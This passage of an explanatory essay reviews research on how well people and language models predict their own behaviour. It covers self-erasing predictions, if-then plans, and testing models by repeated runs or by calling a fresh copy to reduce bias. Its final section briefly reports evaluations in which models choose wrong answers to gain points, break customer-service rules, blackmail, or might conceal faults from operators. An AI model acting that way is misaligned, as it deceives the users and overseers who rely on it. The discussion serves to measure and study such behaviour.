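Most forecasters in the courage experiments knew they would never face the situation. In *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, Armor and Sackett (2006) tested whether this makes people careless. They showed 38 students a list of 32 objects, such as a safety pin and a party invitation, and asked how many they could find on campus in 30 minutes. Half the students knew they were about to try. The others thought they were only evaluating the game. After making their predictions, they learned that they had to play it.

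In a second study, 75 Yale students predicted how many of 20 difficult verbal questions they would answer correctly. Again, only half knew in advance that they would take the test.

| | Predicted | Achieved | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, test not expected | 16.7 | 10.8 | 0.44 |
| Objects, test expected | 10.3 | 11.2 | 0.76 |
| Questions, test not expected | 11.9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| Questions, test expected | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0.52 |

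Students who expected the test were not over-optimistic, and their predictions also ranked them better than the predictions of students who did not expect it (0.76 against 0.44). With groups of 19, that gap could be chance, but it widened to 0.79 against 0.33 and became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how long each student had taken. Both groups did about equally well on the test, so the difference lay in their predictions.

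So the studies of obedience and harassment may exaggerate how poorly people know themselves. Someone about to face a stern experimenter may think harder about him than someone filling in a form. But people can still be too optimistic when the test is real. The students overestimated how many daffodils they would buy in a real charity drive, and some of those who agreed to tell a funny story in five days' time backed out when the day came. The tasks also differ, since finding safety pins and answering verbal questions takes skill and effort, while telling the story took nerve. It would still be sensible for a hospital to ask nurses what they would do in a drill next Tuesday, and not only in an imaginary emergency.

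Having people predict while emotionally aroused is another way to bring the real situation closer. The frightening film made students' answers more realistic by making them more reluctant, which would not have helped Rachman's bomb-disposal novices, who were already too reluctant. Those experiments also didn't show that frightened people were better at ranking themselves against others, so an interviewer who unsettles every applicant may lower the average self-rating without learning which applicants to trust.

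### Predictions that change what people do

In three experiments reported in 1980, Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, then had someone make it. Others received the request without predicting first. The figures here come from Spangenberg and Greenwald.

| Request | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting | Agreed without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
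| Collect for a cancer charity for three hours | 48% | 31% | 4% |
| Sing the national anthem by telephone | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 29% | 33% | 67% |

People asked to predict their behaviour overestimated their willingness to collect for charity and underestimated their willingness to sing or write the essay. They then collected far more often, and sang or wrote the essay less often, than they would have if nobody had asked. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making the prediction moved people's behaviour towards it.

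This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to live up to what they say, which McGeer thinks they try to do. In a later experiment, 51% of students who had predicted whether they would cheat on a take-home quiz did not cheat, compared with 29% of those who had made no prediction. The health club members who had predicted whether they would go made about twice as many visits over the next six months as those who had not.

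The evidence on voting is weaker. For *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned students the evening before a presidential election. All 32 students who had to predict whether they would vote said they would, and about 87% did, compared with about 62% of those who made no prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the result falls just short of significance under a standard correction for small samples. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance.

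Two larger studies found that asking people to predict their behavior had no effect on it. Among 1,139 people before a Senate election, turnout was 86% with a prediction and 87% without one. Turnout was already so high that the question could hardly have raised it. In a study of 390 university alumni, 46% pledged a donation whether or not anyone had asked them to predict it. The researchers thought the alumni had seen the question as an attempt to manipulate them, since it came from the university that wanted the money. A job applicant might well see it the same way when an employer asks whether he would report fraud.

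Spangenberg and Greenwald combined all 11 tests they could find and got an average correlation of 0.13 between making a prediction and acting in line with it. Leaving out the two large studies that failed to find the effect raised it to 0.21. Their method underweighted large studies, and weighting each study by its number of participants instead gives about 0.07. The explanations for the failures are reasonable, but the effect is largest in the smallest studies, a pattern that also appears when unsuccessful small studies go unpublished.

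None of these people had to overcome fear of injury or of an angry superior. The effect seems to occur mainly with acts that people approve of and can't confidently predict from experience. Courage fits both conditions, so saying she would stand firm may make a woman somewhat more likely to do so. If the singing and essay results carry over, she may also become more likely to give way if she says she probably would.

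This makes predictions harder for researchers to score. In the charity experiment, people overestimated themselves by 17 percentage points compared with what they then did, but by 44 points compared with what people did when nobody had asked them for a prediction. Correlations between predictions and behavior can also be too high, because some of those who predicted they would agree may have done so only to be consistent.

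A more recent experiment shows the same problem when people's predictions are too low. In *Metacognition of curiosity*, participants predicted how often they would turn over cards to get information of no use to them, and then turned over more than they had predicted. A group that made no prediction turned over even more. Measuring only the first group would have understated how curious people are.

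Adding a group that faces the test without predicting, as Sherman did, solves this problem for the level error but not for the correlation. For the correlation, researchers can at best ask well in advance and hide the question among others, as McKinlay and Norton did when they asked about spiders as well as public speaking. Armor and Sackett also checked whether students who expected the hunt had stopped looking once they reached the number they had predicted. This is unlikely, because those students finished no earlier than the rest.

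If an employer asks every new employee whether he would report fraud, she needs to know how often people report it after being asked. If she only wants to know what her present staff would do, and hasn't asked them, the reporting rate among people who made no prediction is the better guide.

### Plans and practice

A prediction about what someone will do often leaves open when they will start. An if-then plan ties the act to a cue. For example, a nurse who has resolved to report mistakes might decide, "If the surgeon starts to close before we have counted the swabs, I will say 'Stop, we need to count.'" She then doesn't have to work out in the operating theatre when to speak or what to say.

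Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that people who made these plans were more successful in reaching their goals, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. A typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. Most of the goals were everyday ones, such as exercising or finishing a piece of work, and the effect may well be smaller for acts that people fear.

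Such plans should help most when people fail because they hesitate or miss their chance, as bystanders often do. The cue works like the reminder in Koehler and Poon's survey, except that the situation provides it. A plan helps less when someone recognises the moment but is too frightened to act.

Asking about plans could also improve the employer's evidence, since Poon and colleagues found that people put too much weight on the strength of their intentions. An applicant who can say whom he would tell about a fraud, and what he would do if that person were involved, has offered evidence besides his determination. He may have made up the plan during the interview, but he would still leave with more of a plan than he had before.

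Graded practice helps more, because it gives people some experience to report. A nurse could correct a student, then question a colleague of her own rank, and then challenge a surgeon in a drill. Training made Rachman's novices far more willing to deal with bombs. That is good evidence that practice changes people, but weaker evidence that it helps them predict their own behavior, because so few of the operators then failed that there was little to predict.

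Infantry service and hoaxes did little for those novices, so the practice probably has to resemble the danger closely. A nurse who has challenged an actor playing a surgeon has learned what to say, but she may not have learned how she will feel when the real surgeon can affect her next promotion.

### Running a model instead of asking it

Counting what a language model does in repeated runs is more reliable than asking it, but the count is still uncertain. If a model follows a rule in all of 100 runs, it could break the rule up to about 3% of the time, which is a lot for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

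When nobody has tested a model, results from similar models may help, depending on the behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the average behaviour of the other models predicted where a model would choose a wrong answer to gain points (a correlation of 0.89), but not where it would break an airline's rules (−0.09). Evidently, the same scoring schemes lead different models to choose wrong answers, but models break customer-service rules in different situations. A company can use other models' results to find situations where most models misbehave, but it can't assume that its own model is typical.

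Unlike a person, a model can also send a question to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this with asking a model to imagine its own answer. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in versions that mentioned the person's race and gender and one that left them out. The researchers could therefore see what a model decided without knowing these facts, and whether it could work out that decision when it did know them.

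The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from the answers they gave without the information. The distances are in log odds of a yes, so 0 would be a perfect match.

| Instruction to a model that knew the person's race and gender | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
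| Answer only the redacted version, shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

When the models were asked what they would have decided in slightly different circumstances, their answers were further from their actual decisions in those circumstances than if they had made no adjustment at all. Some of the instructions did reduce the models' average favouritism towards particular groups.

A fresh copy of the model that receives only the redacted question has no difficulty ignoring the removed information, because it never sees it. Its answer is an instance of the behaviour rather than a description of it. Calling a copy is therefore no evidence that the model has privileged access to itself, since an engineer who sent the same question to the same model would learn just as much.

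The models often failed to use the copy well. Christian and Mazor asked them what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, and gave them a tool for calling a copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. Their messages to the copy sometimes revealed the person's gender through a pronoun, and sometimes left out the question, as if the copy could see the conversation.

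Those slips point to the main weakness of any simulated test. A copy responds only to the details the tester includes, and the tester may not know which ones matter. A paragraph can describe the whole situation for a loan decision, but whether an agent would conceal a fault from its operator may depend on a remark in an old email or on what the agent did in the previous 200 steps.

Blandfort and Pawar found that inventing a substitute for the original tests is hard, even with the original questions to copy. Scenarios that another AI model wrote from only a short description of each behaviour were hardly better overall than scenarios based on those questions. A model's conduct in the description-based scenarios had an average correlation of 0.14 with its conduct in the original tests. For blackmail and similar acts the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.27 for scenarios based on the original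 questions.

Giving the copy the actual files and messages would remove much of this problem. But if its tools work, the copy can do real damage, and if they only appear to work, it may notice. Either way, the developer can do this only for situations that have arisen or that she has thought of.
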